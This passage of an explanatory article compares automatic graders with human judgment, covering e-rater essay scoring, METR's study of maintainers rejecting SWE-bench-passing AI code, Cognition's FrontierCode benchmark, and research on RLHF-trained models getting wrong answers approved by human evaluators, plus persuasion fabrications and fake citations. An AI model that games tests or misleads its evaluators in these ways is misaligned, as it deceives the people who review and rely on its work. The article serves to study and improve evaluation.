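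Adding e-rater's score to one reader's also helps less than adding a second reader's. In a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, ETS compared essay scores with trained readers' grades for other writing by the same students. The correlation was 0.31 for one reader's score, 0.33 for one reader combined with e-rater, and 0.38 for two readers.

### How tests grade a change to a program

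Software developers also use automatic graders. They evaluate a proposed change to a program by running tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program gives the expected results. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for AI systems that write code, uses two kinds of test. Some fail on the original program and must pass after the change, to show that it fixed the problem. Others pass on the original program and must still pass after the change, to show that it broke nothing else.

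Suppose a calendar program gives the wrong number of days for February, and the test checks February 2023. A change that makes the program return 28 for every February will pass that test and the tests for the other months, but the program will be wrong in every leap year. A developer who reads the code may notice this at once.

SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that works the same way, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as a human-checked selection from a larger set. Each project's maintainers decide which changes to merge, or accept into the program.

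### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested whether maintainers agree with these automatic grades. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed, but METR did not tell them who had written each one.

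The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the best achievable rate and rescaled the other figures to match, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' changes was still about 24 percentage points below the rate at which the models passed the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass.

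Without the allowance, METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. If maintainers accept 68% of good changes and never accept a bad one, about 55% of these AI changes were good. If they also accept one bad change in ten, the share of good ones falls to about 47%. The 68% rests on only 47 changes, and the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. That range would put the share of good AI changes between 46% and 68% if maintainers accept no bad ones. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

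The maintainers judged the human changes to be about 90% of the way to a merge on average, so most of the human changes they refused were probably close to acceptable. To check whether fussiness explained the gap, METR repeated the analysis, counting any change the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to a merge as acceptable. The results were very similar, so the maintainers were not refusing AI changes merely over small details.

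### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change. Some changes did not solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. When the maintainers refused a change because it did not work, they corrected the test's mistake about the thing it was meant to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed far more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed the tests and did not work properly.

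A refusal for poor style is different, because the tests do not measure style. The code may do what the tests require and still be hard to maintain, so the maintainer may be right to refuse it. The passing grade is a mistaken high score only if someone takes it to mean the code is ready to use.

Distrust of AI is unlikely to explain most of the refusals, since METR did not tell maintainers whether a human or an AI wrote each change. It could still have played some part, because METR acknowledges that maintainers may have guessed from the style that an AI had written a change, or recognised human changes already in the program.

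Automated tests can also reject good code. The maintainers looked at a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution for only one problem. But in February 2026 OpenAI said that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Those faults produce mistaken low scores, so they cannot explain why maintainers refused code that had passed.

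The refusal rate may be lower for current models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after feedback. METR also thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The tests may have left out much of what maintainers care about, and the study does not show that the models had learned to exploit them.

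### Benchmarks that imitate a maintainer

Newer benchmarks are meant to cover what the tests leave out. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the AI company Cognition that grades code on whether a maintainer would merge it. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, meaning one whose failure would stop a merge.

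In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The user would see the same message either way, so the change would pass an ordinary test. It failed the maintainer's criterion because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the function.

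FrontierCode also grades the tests that an AI writes for its own change. These tests must fail on the original program, since a test that passes both before and after the change is no evidence that the change works. For qualities such as readability, a language model reads the change and scores it against written instructions. Lu and colleagues found these criteria much harder to check than ordinary tests, because two working solutions can deserve different scores. They therefore use tests wherever there is a definite right answer, and each task's author must write four solutions of different quality to check that the grader scores them differently.

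The task authors also try to fool the grader, as the essay writers did in 2001. Each one acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for further loopholes. Cognition reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new ones concern thoroughness, such as whether the AI has fixed a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

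These criteria record maintainers' judgment in advance, but the grading is still automatic, and an AI could learn to meet the criteria without writing code that a maintainer would want. Repeating METR's experiment with code changes that pass FrontierCode would show how often this happens.

### Answers trained to win approval

The essay readers and maintainers noticed many faults that the automatic graders missed. The evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did much worse. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings and so serves as an automatic grader, and the first model then learns to give answers that this grader scores highly.

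The researchers tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. The table shows how often the evaluators approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

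| Task and automatic grader | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, grader built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general-purpose grader | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the answers hardly any more accurate. With the grader built for the reading task, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they were not making less effort.

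For programming, the researchers used a grader that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

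This grader's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators, so code that exploited the grader's weaknesses was likely to exploit theirs too. The readers in the e-rater study had an advantage because they judged essays differently from the program. For example, a repeated paragraph earned points from e-rater but looked absurd to a person.

Later work has cast doubt on how the models came to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their evidence is not comprehensive, since they reran only one setting.

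The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It is less of a problem for the finding about the evaluators, who did approve more wrong answers after the model had trained against a faulty grader. But those evaluators had little time and knew the material less well than maintainers know their own projects.

Newer research suggests that training for approval does not always make falsehoods harder to spot. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examined models trained to persuade, for example by arguing a murder case from 1804 before a judge. As training went on, the models' fabrications became more obvious, but the models got worse at recognising them. A human reviewer might therefore catch false claims that a model misses when checking its own work.

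A reviewer can learn little about whether a reference is invented from its appearance, and has to look it up to be sure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer that is sourced and one that only looks sourced can be told apart only if someone checks, and that the usual collection of human ratings skips this laborious step.
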